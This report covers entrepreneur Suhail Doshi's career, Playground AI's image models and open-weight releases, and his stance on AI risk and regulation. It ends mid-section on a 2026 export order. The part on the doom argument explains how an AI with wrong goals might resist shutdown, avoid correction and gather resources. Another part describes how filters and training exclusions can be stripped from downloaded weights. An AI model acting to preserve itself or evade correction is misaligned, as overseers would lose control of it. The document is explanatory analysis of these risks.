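# Suhail Doshi's opposition to AI doom arguments and restrictive AI regulation

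## Suhail Doshi's companies and the record of his views

Suhail Doshi is a software entrepreneur based in the United States. He founded the analytics company Mixpanel, the cloud-browser company Mighty and the image-generation company Playground AI, and he posts on X as @Suhail. His views bear on disputes over how fast AI is advancing and how dangerous it is, whether companies should let the public download their models, and how strictly the law should regulate developers. California's legislature tried to set strict rules for them in 2024 with the bill SB 1047. Much of the disagreement is about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control of the future. A doom argument is an argument that advanced AI is likely, or likely enough to matter, to cause such a catastrophe. No dated post or interview has been found in which Doshi addresses extinction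 or SB 1047, so the evidence supports a narrower description of his views than the label "opponent of AI doom".

### Mixpanel and Mighty

Doshi founded Mixpanel in 2009, when he was 20. Its software shows companies what people do on their websites and apps. He got the idea during an internship, when he noticed how much data analysis his employer was doing and wondered whether it would use a product for the job. According to *Suhail Doshi*, an unsigned online profile, he dropped out of Arizona State University that year to join Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches new startups, and remained Mixpanel's chief executive until 2018.

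In Latent Space's *The AI-First Graphics Editor*, a podcast interview from December 2023, Doshi described a machine-learning team that Mixpanel had around 2015 or 2016 to make predictions from its large store of behavioural data. The team built one feature to predict which users would abandon a product, another to predict which would convert (sign up or buy, say), and a third to flag surprises such as a jump in traffic from one region. Most of the work used logistic regression, an old statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome from a set of inputs. It "never quite seemed very groundbreaking", he said, and the team never grew past four or five people. He took online courses from fast.ai, a teaching project for programmers, and went back to them years later. He readily says that he has no doctorate in anything related to AI. He learned the technology by building products,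 which makes him a good source on what models could do for customers in a given year but gives him no special authority on where the technology leads.

His next company, Mighty, ran a customer's web browser on a powerful computer in a data centre and streamed the picture to the customer's own machine. In his pitch, which is still on Product Hunt's *Suhail* page, he promised that customers could open more than 50 tabs without a slowdown and run a popular design program twice as fast. Most of the applications people used had moved onto the web, so the browser had in effect become the operating system. Doshi reasoned that if it ran in a data centre, nobody would need to think about upgrading a computer again.

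He gave up after three and a half years. In a thread on 13 November 2022, Doshi (2022) wrote that Mighty could make things about twice as fast but not five or ten times, which he summed up as "Ok business, not mass market changing." The obstacle was that web pages run on the programming language JavaScript, which executes mostly on a single thread, one instruction after another on one processor core. A data centre can supply dozens of cores and ample memory, but a program that uses one core gains almost nothing from the others. Only a faster core would have helped, and single-core speeds were levelling off at all the big manufacturers. He dismissed changing JavaScript itself as a fool's errand.

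The arithmetic in neural networks, by contrast, splits into enormous numbers of operations that chips can carry out at the same time, so a building full of processors does speed it up. Doshi told Latent Space that AI was in some ways a continuation of what he had believed at Mighty, and that the models themselves might turn out to be the new kind of computer he had wanted. So he came to AI already convinced that moving computation into data centres would change what software could do.

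### From an address bar to image generation

The change of direction began with a side project. In the first half of 2022, while waiting for his team to finish other work, Doshi started building an address bar that could predict where a user wanted to go. Mighty had adapted Chromium, the open-source browser beneath Google's Chrome, and he found that its address bar used very little machine learning and consisted mostly of if-then rules. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Pixel Revolution with Playground AI's Suhail Doshi*, an interview from early 2023, he guessed that Google's product managers were terrified to change it because any fall in searches could cost billions of dollars. To build his own version, he retook the courses, sought out researchers, and talked with OpenAI about getting its language model GPT-3 to answer fast enough. His team also tried using GPT-3 to summarize blog posts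 in three bullet points and ran into hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently.

Doshi then became interested in image generation after two releases. In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into images and which Doshi regards as the first truly viral moment for generative AI. Four months later Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which roughly matched it. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, but Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone could download and run it. Such models are called open-weight, whether or not their data and training code are public. Doshi got a preview through Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, a week or two before the public release, and could experiment with the model on his own.

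Late one night, Doshi listed in his notes every kind of AI company he could think of. Some firms tracked training runs, which bored him because it was close to what Mixpanel did. Others ran models for paying customers or helped them train faster. He also listed makers of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Near the end of the list, he wrote the word "prompt" with a question mark. He had watched OpenAI's Playground, a test page for GPT-3, change from a bare text box into a panel of sliders and settings, and he concluded that prompting needed its own product. He named his company Playground in homage to that page.

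Images suited the idea better than text because they lend themselves to visual controls, and Doshi did not believe people would keep typing commands into a box to get a picture. He also saw many companies working on language and few on graphics. Before committing, he asked Aditya Ramesh, co-creator of DALL-E 2, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether they meant to build a proper product around their image model, and offered to drop his plan if they did. OpenAI chose to concentrate on language. Doshi, who makes music, also wanted to build a creative tool because he would happily work on one until three in the morning.

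Doshi's accounts of when Playground began differ slightly. In a November 2022 thread, he said the team would begin on creative tools that week, but in a Cognitive Revolution interview released on 3 February 2023, he called Playground four or five months old, which puts its start in September or October. He let "a whole bunch of people go" because of the switch, and compared keeping the old staff to running a band with too many drummers.

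### Playground's business

Playground began as a website where users generated an image from a text description and then edited it by erasing objects, repainting regions or extending the scene past its edges. Doshi aimed it at people who had taste but lacked the skill to use Photoshop. He called the early product "kind of a toy" and a glorified image generator, and he expected hobbyists to use it first and businesses later.

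Playground had an unusually large free plan, which gave each user 1,000 images a day. Doshi chose that limit because nine in ten users had stayed under it when there was no limit. The average user made 45 to 50. Doshi said some rivals gave away about 100 a month and then sold credits. A paid plan doubled Playground's allowance. His approach drew partly on Mixpanel, where he had charged by the quantity of data and learned that usage is a poor measure of value. He reasoned that someone may need 50 attempts to get one good picture, and that charging for each would be like charging a painter per brushstroke. He could afford the free plan partly because Mighty had left him with a couple of million dollars' worth of machines and a team that knew how to buy and house its own hardware.

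Free users also produced data. Doshi described a loop in which a passable product attracts people, their ratings and edits help researchers train better models, and better models improve the product. He thought the firms that repeated this loop fastest would be among the biggest in the world. By December 2023 his users were making millions of images a day, and Latent Space reported that the company had raised $40 million.

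At first, Playground relied heavily on models that other people had released. One was InstructPix2Pix, a research model that edits pictures according to written instructions. Doshi told The Cognitive Revolution that his team had read the paper and was preparing to train its own version when the researchers published their weights on a Thursday. The team put its other work aside, worked through Sunday and launched an editing feature on Monday afternoon. The free release saved months of work, but Doshi said AI companies generally had to worry that the next one could make months of their own work worthless.

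Such borrowing usually involves fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a narrower purpose. Building a model from scratch takes far more training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, and lawmakers have since used that quantity to decide which models a rule should cover. Doshi said Stable Diffusion cost $600,000 to train. He said Playground had started with a product and was working toward a foundation model, while companies like OpenAI had done the reverse. By the end of 2023, Playground had trained and released its own model.

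The product later moved towards everyday design. In September 2024, *Democratizing the Future of AI in Image Generation with Suhail Doshi*, published by the venture firm Initialized, described it as a tool for T-shirts, logos, social media posts and memes. According to Playground's product log (2025), a May 2025 update let users insert transparent images into their designs.

On 5 December 2025, about a month after the company's acquisition closed, Playground (2025) announced in *Playground's Next Chapter* that a new team was in charge. The announcement doesn't name the buyer or give a price. It says the service will continue, and it thanks Doshi by name as one of the previous team, who had helped with the handover. In July 2025, news reports collected on NDTV's *Suhail Doshi* page still identified him as Playground's co-founder. It is unclear what he has worked on in 2026.

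The sale matters for interpreting his opinions. His long interviews with a known date run from February 2023 to September 2024, when he headed a company that depended on image models and benefited from other people's releases. A rule restricting either would have affected his business. That is a reason to examine his arguments closely, but not to assume he made them in bad faith. He also had friends on both sides of the open-model question. Mostaque gave him early access to Stable Diffusion, and Altman advised him on how to run a research team.

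### Posts, interviews and outlines

Doshi's posts on X are dated and are the most direct evidence of what he thinks, but they are also the least detailed. In his thread on Mighty, he stated the decision, the reason and the figure of two times in a few lines. He gave a fuller account, comparing web pages with neural networks, only in a conversation a year later. Old posts are also hard to search, and some are easiest to find as copies on other sites, such as the technology site HackerNoon, which reproduced the Mighty thread. Failing to find a post on a subject is therefore weak evidence that he never wrote one.

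The two interviews with full transcripts carry more weight because they preserve his reasons and hesitations. The first Cognitive Revolution conversation, with the AI entrepreneur Nathan Labenz and his co-host Erik Torenberg, runs for 83 minutes and does not touch on extinction or regulation. The Latent Space interview took place two days after Playground released its second model, so most of it concerns that model. Political deepfakes and harmful images come up after about 38 minutes, when a host asks about sexual and copyrighted material. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) comes up in passing near the end. The transcripts of these spoken answers contain slips, so a single odd word is weak evidence of what Doshi thinks. For example, he appears to say that "fortunately" Mighty did not work, where the context plainly calls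 for "unfortunately".

Labenz interviewed Doshi again for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Pixel Revolution Part 2 with Suhail Doshi, Founder of Playground AI* (2024), released on 26 January. This time they discussed policy. According to the show's timestamps, they spent about six minutes on what the rules for generative AI should be, three on revenue sharing in music streaming as a parallel, and more than four on the minimum standards that application developers should meet. The timestamps don't indicate which side Doshi took.

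The same limit applies to his interview with The Gradient, an AI podcast, whose outline lists three minutes on open source and Playground's strategy, six on when to stop open-sourcing, and four on his thoughts about AGI discourse. The heading about when to stop is weak evidence that he thought companies should at some point keep their models to themselves, because the wording may be the interviewer's alone and the reason for stopping could as easily be commercial as safety-related. Doshi also gave an interview to Big Technology, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's newsletter and podcast. His conversation with Initialized, which coincided with the launch of Playground's third model, survives in a short written recap about products and his view that investors and researchers neglected image models.

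## AI progress, extinction claims and nearer harms

Most of what Doshi has said about AI's future concerns how quickly image models will improve and how hard they are to build. These forecasts matter to the dispute over extinction because slower progress would leave more time to learn how to control powerful systems. But Doshi made them to explain his market and his company's plans, and offered none of them as a reason to dismiss existential risk.

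### How fast he expected AI to improve

In December 2023 Doshi told Latent Space that graphics was in its "GPT-2 moment". GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, wrote fluent paragraphs, but few businesses found a use for it. Doshi thought image models were stuck at the same stage: people typed a description, got a striking picture with mangled hands, and perhaps put it on a blog. He blamed a lack of investment. That February he had told The Cognitive Revolution that his own company should have something like a GPT-2 for pixels within the year. He was still discussing the gap between language and image models with Initialized in September 2024, so he seems to have held this view throughout.

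The comparison implies steep future gains, since GPT-3 followed GPT-2 by about a year and GPT-4 arrived in 2023. Doshi wanted a model with abilities that were still missing, such as keeping a face the same from one picture to the next, putting small print on a milk carton, or making his son smile in a holiday photograph. His favourite test was to ask for a horse riding an astronaut, but models kept drawing an astronaut riding a horse. He expected one general model to replace the chains of narrow ones that hobbyists used to repair eyes and hands, just as general models had already replaced narrow ones in language.

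Doshi was right that image generation had much room to improve. In March 2025 OpenAI built it into its general-purpose model GPT-4o, which could write legible text in a picture and edit a photograph from a plain instruction. But the advance came from a language-model company with a huge budget rather than an image specialist like Doshi's Playground. His comparison of the field to GPT-2 had also served as a pitch for Playground, because a field at that stage is worth investing in.

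He also predicted that frontier research would stay difficult. "You cannot just raise $100 million" and expect a foundation model, he told The Cognitive Revolution. A company also had to hire good researchers and find clever ideas, and extra money couldn't make all of this happen at once. He had once expected language models to become commodities, but grew less sure as his own team's research went on. Altman had warned him that research takes about ten times as long as building a web app.

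Doshi also reported that the founders and engineers he met at AI dinners broadly agreed that developers might use up most of the public internet's data by the end of 2023. Much more data was privately held, for instance inside mobile apps, so he advised investors to look for companies with their own data.

Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a 2025 interview with OpenAI's former head of research, Bob McGrew, gives this prediction some support. McGrew described diminishing returns from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. But he doubted that private data protects a company for long, because AI can now redo the surveys and case studies that once made such data expensive to collect. His main exception was records that customers entrust to a firm, such as those of their investments.

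AI could still advance suddenly even when research is difficult and data is scarce. If clever ideas matter as much as Doshi thought, a jump could come with little warning, and nobody can forecast the pace of progress from budgets alone.

Doshi wasn't predicting that AI progress would stall. The outline of his interview with The Gradient, released in May 2024, includes the quotation "Benchmarks are not prepared for how powerful these models will become".

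His clearest remark on AGI comes at the end of the Latent Space interview. He said people tend to assume that vision, language and audio will merge into one system and that AGI will follow, but he suspected there were "far more modalities than meets the eye". He imagined a foundation model of physics, covering fluids and every other kind of interaction on Earth, and wondered whether researchers were wrong to think they could approximate everything with tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. He then partly withdrew this doubt, agreeing with a dinner companion that a token is only a unit of information. He later discussed whether AI can reason and understand the physical world on the Big Technology Podcast, whose outline also lists AI's value to humanity.

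### The doom argument and what his views say to it

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, wrote about AI risk in 2025, in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. He describes opinion on the subject as a spectrum. At one end are people who want to accelerate AI whatever the consequences, because they believe it has done no harm so far and will bring wealth and cures. At the other end are people who expect AI systems to become superhuman at enough tasks to gain control.

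The argument for the second view starts from the leading companies' stated goal of building systems that outperform people at nearly everything, including planning, persuasion, programming and research. A system like that, working on long tasks with access to computers and money, could get around most obstacles, including people trying to switch it off.

Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well. The next step in the argument is that many different goals could produce the same good scores. A model that wants to help people and a model that wants their approval will behave alike as long as helping wins approval, and may differ only in a situation that training never covered. Engineers can't tell which goal a model has by looking inside it. Connor Leahy, founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, told Clearer Thinking in June 2023 that neural networks are grown,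 not written. When the host objected to his claim that we have no idea how they work, he amended it to "basically no idea". He said he couldn't explain why a GPT model gave one answer and not another, or go in and patch it.

An AI system with the wrong goal can be dangerous without malice, because staying switched on, gathering resources and avoiding correction will usually help it achieve that goal, whatever it is. Engineers ordinarily learn from crashes, but AI developers may not get that chance. They can practise on weaker systems, but they can't fully test whether their methods work on a system able to overpower them until they build one. If the methods fail, that system can prevent a second try. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, puts the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026), and even far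 smaller odds would justify a large effort to prevent one.

Critics dispute that there will be a single decisive moment. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two former researchers at the forecasting group Epoch AI, prefer to think about many AI systems developing alongside society under economic pressure, rather than one AGI that brings either utopia or doom. If they are right, flaws should show up while systems are still weak, and other systems and institutions can help contain them. But developers use similar training methods, so many systems could share the same flaw, and competition gives firms a reason to hand over decisions to AI before anyone has found it. Much depends on two questions that neither side can yet settle by experiment: whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually enough for mistakes to be survivable, and whether good behaviour in today's models will carry over to much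 stronger ones.

Doshi's views on progress mainly affect the timing of this argument. If frontier research is hard, superhuman systems will arrive later, but several very rich companies are doing the research anyway. A shortage of public data could also delay these systems, unless developers find other data or better methods. His point about modalities might mean that a complete AGI is further off than people think, but a system that can't simulate a fluid could still do immense damage through code, persuasion and money.

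He also believes that "human plus machine is the best end result, at least for art". He reasoned that art is for humans, and that people enjoy knowing a person made it, much as they go to concerts even though the recording sounds better. Buyers of software or chemical research have little reason to feel that way, so his belief doesn't show that people will keep a role in the work where loss of control would matter most.

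None of this addresses the claims that training fails to fix a system's goals and that there may be no second try. Someone could accept everything Doshi has said in these interviews and think extinction either likely or absurd. Labenz, who interviewed him, shows how easily someone could agree with Doshi and still think extinction likely. Labenz is an enthusiastic builder of AI products who tested OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour before release. In a conversation that 80,000 Hours published after Altman's brief removal from OpenAI in November 2023, he said that control measures were nowhere near ready for AI that is better than people at everything.

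The worry was also present in Doshi's circle. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) lists Altman among the signatories of a one-sentence 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The investor Marc Andreessen, by contrast, promised a techno-utopia and mocked the "doomers".

The dispute reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post warning that AI could kill everyone. The post drew more than 100 million views within days. Fortune notes that Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint about safety. Some readers thought Coxon's warning was a campaign to win regulation or raise share prices. Goedecke replies in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many researchers sincerely believe this, and that people in the field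 have written about it since the mid-2000s. His reply rebuts the publicity theory, but it doesn't show that the researchers are right.

Doshi's dated interviews stop two years before Coxon's resignation, so there is no telling whether the renewed debate moved him.

### Harms he takes seriously

Doshi has been much more definite about the harm people do with AI. In December 2023 he called political deepfakes one of the biggest risks of the coming American election year. He gave the example of an uncle or aunt who has barely heard of ChatGPT and has just watched a video of President Biden saying something he never said. Doshi expected the problem to last beyond 2024.

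Fraudsters have since exploited the same relatives more directly. A guest on another episode of Clearer Thinking described how fraudsters clone a person's voice from social media, use it to call a grandparent and tearfully report an arrest, and then pass the call to a supposed lawyer. Many voice-cloning services had no controls, and others only asked users to tick a box confirming they had permission. Doshi was right that convincing fakes would reach people unprepared for them, but these cases don't show how much deepfakes affected any election.

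He also worried about sexual images of real people. A model that can draw nudes and keep a face consistent can put a real person's face on a naked body. Doshi said Playground's staff saw "very, very unsavory, terrible things" every day and had just finished a concentrated push on safety. The company removed sexual images from its training data so that its safety filter had less to catch. He did not think training on nudity was wrong in itself, since museums are full of it and a model may learn anatomy from it. He cared about how the model was used, and he found the line hard to draw, partly because school classes used the site. Yet consistent faces were the first thing he named when Latent Space asked what research he wanted to see.

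Heavy use of his own product, Playground, also bothered Doshi. More and more users were reaching its daily limit, and some told him that making pictures cured their anxiety. "Do we want this level of obsession?" he asked in early 2023. He said he almost wanted to keep the limit for that reason, but that he might have to raise it.

At the end of that interview, Labenz asked what life would be like in 2050 for Doshi's son, then 18 months old. Doshi imagined a boy who stays indoors with AI friends that never tire of him. He was deeply uncomfortable with the thought of his son marrying an AI. He expected an AI religion before long, with a god that answers questions, and allowed that it might have good values. He compared his discomfort to what his parents must have felt when he spent his childhood online, leaving open the possibility that he was just getting old.

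### The quarrel with artists

Doshi's best-documented public fight was with illustrators. Around October 2022 he posted images he had generated and wrote that he believed AI art is art. Critics attacked him on Twitter and Reddit for about a week, and he received insults and death threats. He did not find the Reddit thread until a month later because someone had blotted out his name.

Doshi told The Cognitive Revolution that he was defensive at first, then began talking to the critics who were willing. Neither side persuaded the other. He came away thinking that the critics felt threatened because they loved work that barely paid, and software seemed to make it obsolete. He suggested to one of them that people who can draw would get more out of the tools than people who can't, but accepted that someone who loves drawing with a pencil might not enjoy them. He kept his original claim. Playground's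 best users had started signing their pictures, and others couldn't reproduce them, which he took as a sign of real skill. He hoped finer controls would end the habit of borrowing a style by typing an artist's name, such as that of the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski.

Labenz then suggested that AI might make the best artists more valuable and give everyone else new abilities, while middling professionals lost income. Doshi replied with the history of the drum machine. Musicians once had to learn an instrument, he said, but then a cheap box let people sample sounds and loop eight bars, which led to hip hop. Later, software put an entire orchestra on a laptop and let producers like Skrillex make sounds that no instrument could. Bands still kept playing guitars. Doshi expected image generators to lead to something just as new.

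*Art and the science of generative AI*, a 2023 academic paper, draws the same parallel. It describes how critics denounced digital sampling as the end of music before sampling helped create hip hop and drum'n'bass. It also notes that traditional animators feared computers would replace them, but that jobs in computer animation grew.

But Doshi's reply did not address the middling professionals Labenz had asked about. A new genre can flourish while the people who worked in the old one earn less. A drum machine also still needs someone to compose the track, while a song generator can produce a finished one after training on recordings by the musicians it now competes with. It can make in moments a song that might take a musician days or weeks. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) points out that publishers of AI-generated songs can earn the same streaming revenue as human artists at a fraction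 of the production cost. It also discusses The Velvet Sundown, a band that appeared on Spotify in June 2025 and quickly gathered more than 850,000 monthly listeners.

The singer-songwriter Tift Merritt told Policy 360, a Duke University podcast, that a quarter of the music on Spotify was already AI-generated. According to the programme's note, this was an estimate drawn from another streaming service, Deezer, where the figure had since risen to 34%. Both numbers are shares of the catalogue rather than of listening, so they show how much more material now competes for attention but not how much money musicians have lost. At a forum that OpenAI hosted in July 2026, a researcher named Zhang said that AI helps more people finish creative work but can also flood the market with generic content, which makes taste and careful selection more valuable. That favours artists who already have an audience,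 and it is close to the outcome Labenz had described. The comparison with the drum machine doesn't settle whether other artists should be paid when a model learns from their work.

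## Open models and Playground's releases

Doshi argues for sharing models, and his own company, Playground, has both built on open models and released its own. In February 2024 Playground credited the open-source community, especially Stable Diffusion, with making its work possible. Its first model, Playground v1, released in March 2023, was a fine-tune of an existing model. Playground also built an editing feature in a few days from the InstructPix2Pix weights. Having the weights let the team modify the model, and Doshi thought the result was better than the original. A company that only rents access to someone else's model has much less room to make such changes and depends on the owner's prices and rules.

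### Playground v2

In October 2023 Playground switched on a cluster of 256 H100s, then among Nvidia's most powerful AI chips. Less than three months later it released Playground v2, its first model trained from scratch. Anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and Playground permitted commercial use.

The team deliberately copied the architecture, or internal layout, of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which Stability AI had released that July. Hobbyists had already built tools for SDXL, such as ControlNet, which lets a user set a picture's composition with a sketch or a pose, and a new design would have split this community. Doshi told Latent Space that developers could adapt the tools to v2 by changing a line of code and retraining them.

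Playground also published weights from two early stages of training, when the model was learning from images 256 and then 512 pixels wide. Companies usually release only the finished model, after tuning it to people's preferences. Doshi kept meeting academics who had one high-end chip, or eight at most. With the 512-pixel weights, they could test an idea without first paying for months of basic training.

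The evidence that v2 beat SDXL came from Playground's own users. They chose between two images made from the same prompt, without knowing which model had made which. Across 1,000 prompts, they preferred v2 about 70% of the time, which Playground advertised as 2.5 to 1. A standard public set of prompts gave a similar result and, according to Playground, brought the total to more than 2,600. At least seven people judged each pair, and a model needed a two-vote lead to win.

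Those precautions keep one person's whim from deciding a comparison, but the voters had all chosen to use Playground. They were also asked to consider both beauty and fidelity to the prompt, and a single vote can't separate the two. Doshi said that every model failed many of the prompts, such as a giraffe underneath a microwave, so people chose the prettier picture. The test is good evidence that Playground's users liked how v2's images looked, but only weak evidence that v2 followed instructions better.

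At the same time, Playground introduced an automatic test based on MJHQ-30K, a collection of 30,000 images from the rival service Midjourney, with 3,000 in each of ten categories such as people, fashion and logos. An image-recognition network converts these images, and a similar collection from the model under test, into numerical features. The Fréchet Inception Distance then compares the average and spread of the two sets of features. A lower score means a closer match. SDXL scored 9.55 and v2 scored 7.07.

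The score therefore measures resemblance to Midjourney. Doshi chose this comparison because he considered Midjourney the best product available and thought researchers too often compared themselves with something they knew they could beat. But a model with its own beautiful style could score badly, and comparing whole collections can't show whether a particular smile looks right. Doshi called the distance "generally a bad metric" that stops being useful past a certain point.

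### From v2.5 to v3

Playground v2.5 followed in February 2024. The paper *Playground v2.5* (Li, Kamko and colleagues, 2024), which Doshi co-wrote, describes how the team fixed three common faults. One was that SDXL couldn't draw a plain black background. Such models learn by removing noise from pictures, but even the noisiest pictures in SDXL's training kept a trace of the original, so the model never learned to set the overall brightness itself. The team trained v2.5 with noise that hid almost everything. It also balanced the mix of tall, wide and square training pictures, and fine-tuned the model on images users had rated highly to improve faces and hair.

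Playground's own customers preferred v2.5 to SDXL by 4.8 to 1, and they also preferred it to DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5.2, two leading closed models available only through their makers. Its MJHQ-30K score fell to 4.48, but the team had watched that score during training, so it is less useful as an independent check. Playground again released the finished weights for free in early 2024.

The team called v2.5 open-source, but open-weight is more accurate, because open-source licences, as programmers usually understand the term, don't restrict who may use the software or for what. The licence that Playground (2023) attached to v2 let people use, alter and redistribute the model free of charge, with some large exceptions. A company whose core business was making or editing images had to ask for a separate licence once it passed a million monthly users, and Playground could refuse. Nobody could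 use the model or its pictures to improve a different image generator. The v2.5 licence kept both conditions, and *Clarify permission to fine tune*, an edit by justinlau, added a sentence expressly allowing fine-tuning.

Playground had used Midjourney's pictures in MJHQ-30K to check its own model's progress, but a competitor who did the same with Playground's pictures would arguably have broken the licence's ban on improving rival models. Still, image companies often combine free downloads with commercial limits. In 2026 Krea, another maker of image models, required businesses above a revenue threshold to buy an enterprise licence for its downloadable Krea 2.

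In September 2024 Playground changed its approach with v3, a model with 24 billion parameters (individual weights), about eight times as many as v2 (Liu, Akhgari and colleagues, 2024, *Playground v3*). The team built it around Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Earlier image generators had usually used only the final output of the program that reads the prompt. In v3, each layer of the image model draws on the matching layer of Llama, so it can also use the language model's intermediate results. On the team's own test of long, detailed prompts, v3 got 88.6% of the details right, against 80.1% for its nearest rival, Ideogram 2.

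With v3, Playground apparently stopped sharing its best model but continued to share its research. The announcement linked to the product and the paper but offered no download, and there is no known public copy of the weights or licence for them. The team released CapsBench, a test of how well models describe pictures, with 200 images and 2,471 questions. It also reported ideas that had failed and a way to prevent training from collapsing by discarding any batch of data that produced too many extreme adjustments.

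Publishing a paper about a model is a poor substitute for releasing its weights. *Exploring the Deep Fusion of Large Language Models and Diffusion Transformers*, an academic study of the kind of design v3 uses, reports that earlier work often left out key details and training recipes, so it was unclear how good the approach was. Playground's most closed model depended on Meta's decision to release Llama.

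### Doshi's reasons for openness

Doshi explained the release of v2 to Latent Space mainly as a way to give back to the community around Stable Diffusion, which had given Playground a great deal. He hoped that community resembled the Homebrew Computer Club, the 1970s hobbyist group that helped start the personal computer industry. He had watched people turn a research paper into sample code in two days and a model two days later, and soon after that nine competing products had added it as a feature. He also thought open image models had stalled since SDXL, apart from a faster version of lower quality. No dated post by him on the subject has been found.

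Openness was also useful to Playground. Doshi planned to watch what people did with v2 and fix what they disliked in the next version. He didn't make the common arguments in that interview that open models are safer or that they stop a few companies from gaining too much power, and there is no good evidence that either argument was his.

Two days after the release, he said, "Certainly we would train a better model than what we gave out." He may have meant that Playground would keep its best work to itself, or only that its next model would be better. The release of v2.5 two months later favours the second reading, but Playground's handling of v3 fits the first. Between v2.5 and v3, he discussed with The Gradient when to stop open-sourcing.

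### Would models become commodities?

Early in 2023, Doshi tentatively predicted on The Cognitive Revolution that the previous generation of models might become a commodity every two years or so, while the best model would hold its value. He compared this to the market for computer processors and said that customers want the best model available because they have to compete with one another, and that nobody wants GPT-2. He thought fine-tuning gave a company little lasting protection because the next general model can often do the specialized job without extra training.

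If Doshi was right, a company loses little by giving away an old model. But two years now looks too long, because in late 2026 the best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. The comparison isn't exact, since he meant how long a model keeps its commercial value, and the gap measures how soon people can download something about as good. A leading company can still charge for its newest model if it has a newer one by the time others catch up. That part of the forecast doesn't depend on the two-year figure.

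Image models became outdated even faster. Playground promoted v2.5 mainly for the beauty of its images when it released the model in February 2024. By September the company was calling aesthetics a saturated benchmark and promoting v3 for its control of text, colour and layout. Playground may have kept v3 closed because a small company whose lead lasts only months has to make its money in that time, but Doshi's actual reasons are unknown.

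A model that anyone can download isn't necessarily a commodity, either. The weights of Kimi K3, a 2026 language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Few people own machines that can run it. Large businesses that sell access to models also need a separate agreement with Moonshot, whereas the buyer of a commodity can go to another seller.

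### The dispute over releasing weights

The main objection to open release is that it can't be undone. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can ban an abusive user, add a filter or withdraw the model. It has no such power over copies that other people hold. For example, a university computing cluster downloaded v2.5 in May 2025, according to UMass Unity's *Playgroundai* page. That copy is there for research, but it would keep working if Playground deleted the original. Playground's licence for v2 requires users to delete the model if the company ends their licence for breaking its terms, but this is hard to enforce against someone the company can't identify.

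Safeguards are also easy to remove. A website's filter is usually a separate program, and a person who runs the model at home can leave it out. Even the sample code that Playground published for its 256-pixel weights loads the model with watermarking switched off. Playground kept sexual images out of its training data, which offers more lasting protection because the model never learns from them. But someone with a collection of such images can fine-tune the model to generate them.

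Defenders of open models reply that closed models give too much power to a few companies. In *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka argues that open weights let outsiders check companies' claims and keep up with research, and let people use AI without handing over private data. Playground's releases support his point about research. People downloaded v2 more than 135,000 times in one month, and the developers of Stable Cascade, a later image model, used it as a reference. The releases did less to spread commercial power, because their licences restricted the rivals most able to challenge Playground.

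For a while, OpenAI didn't let people generate realistic human faces with DALL-E 2, but it lost control over this when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. Critics of open models can say that Stability AI overrode OpenAI's caution on behalf of everyone, while defenders can point out that OpenAI could no longer decide what images everyone else could make.

The case for release is stronger for most image models. Fake and sexual images do serious harm, but usually to particular people, and websites and courts can act against whoever makes or spreads them. Anyone who wanted to make such images in December 2023 could already use SDXL, so Playground v2 gave abusers little new. This argument is weaker when a release adds a dangerous ability, such as generating consistent faces, which Doshi wanted researchers to work on.

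The arguments for and against open release are both stronger for the most capable general models. A model that can find flaws in software or help someone make a pathogen could let one user harm thousands of people, and its developer might not discover the ability until after the release. If the doom argument is right, such a model might also have the wrong goals, and no company could correct it or shut it down once strangers were running it on their own machines. But control of such a model is also worth far more than control of an image generator, which makes concentrated power a greater concern.

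At 3 billion parameters, v2 was small enough to run on a good home graphics card, and an academic with a single high-end chip could experiment with it. Most of the students and hobbyists Doshi wanted to help can't run a model as large as Kimi K3, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could. His reasons for releasing v2 are therefore much weaker when applied to the most powerful general models. Developers of those models have good reason to test for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights, since waiting would set researchers back some months, while a mistaken release can't be undone.

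## SB 1047 and rules for AI developers

SB 1047 would have made that kind of testing a legal requirement in California. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Startup founders publicly opposed it, but Doshi doesn't appear to have joined them. He is not among the 228 signatories of *Open Letter*, a petition for a veto, though several founders of Black Forest Labs, a rival maker of image models, are. Y Combinator, which had once backed Mixpanel, sent lawmakers its own letter, backed by more than 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. It is unclear whether Playground was one of them.

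Doshi's second interview with The Cognitive Revolution came out before Wiener introduced the bill, so its discussion of rules can't be a response to SB 1047 either.

### Doshi's charge of regulatory capture

Doshi's only known dated statement on AI regulation concerns the federal government and Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

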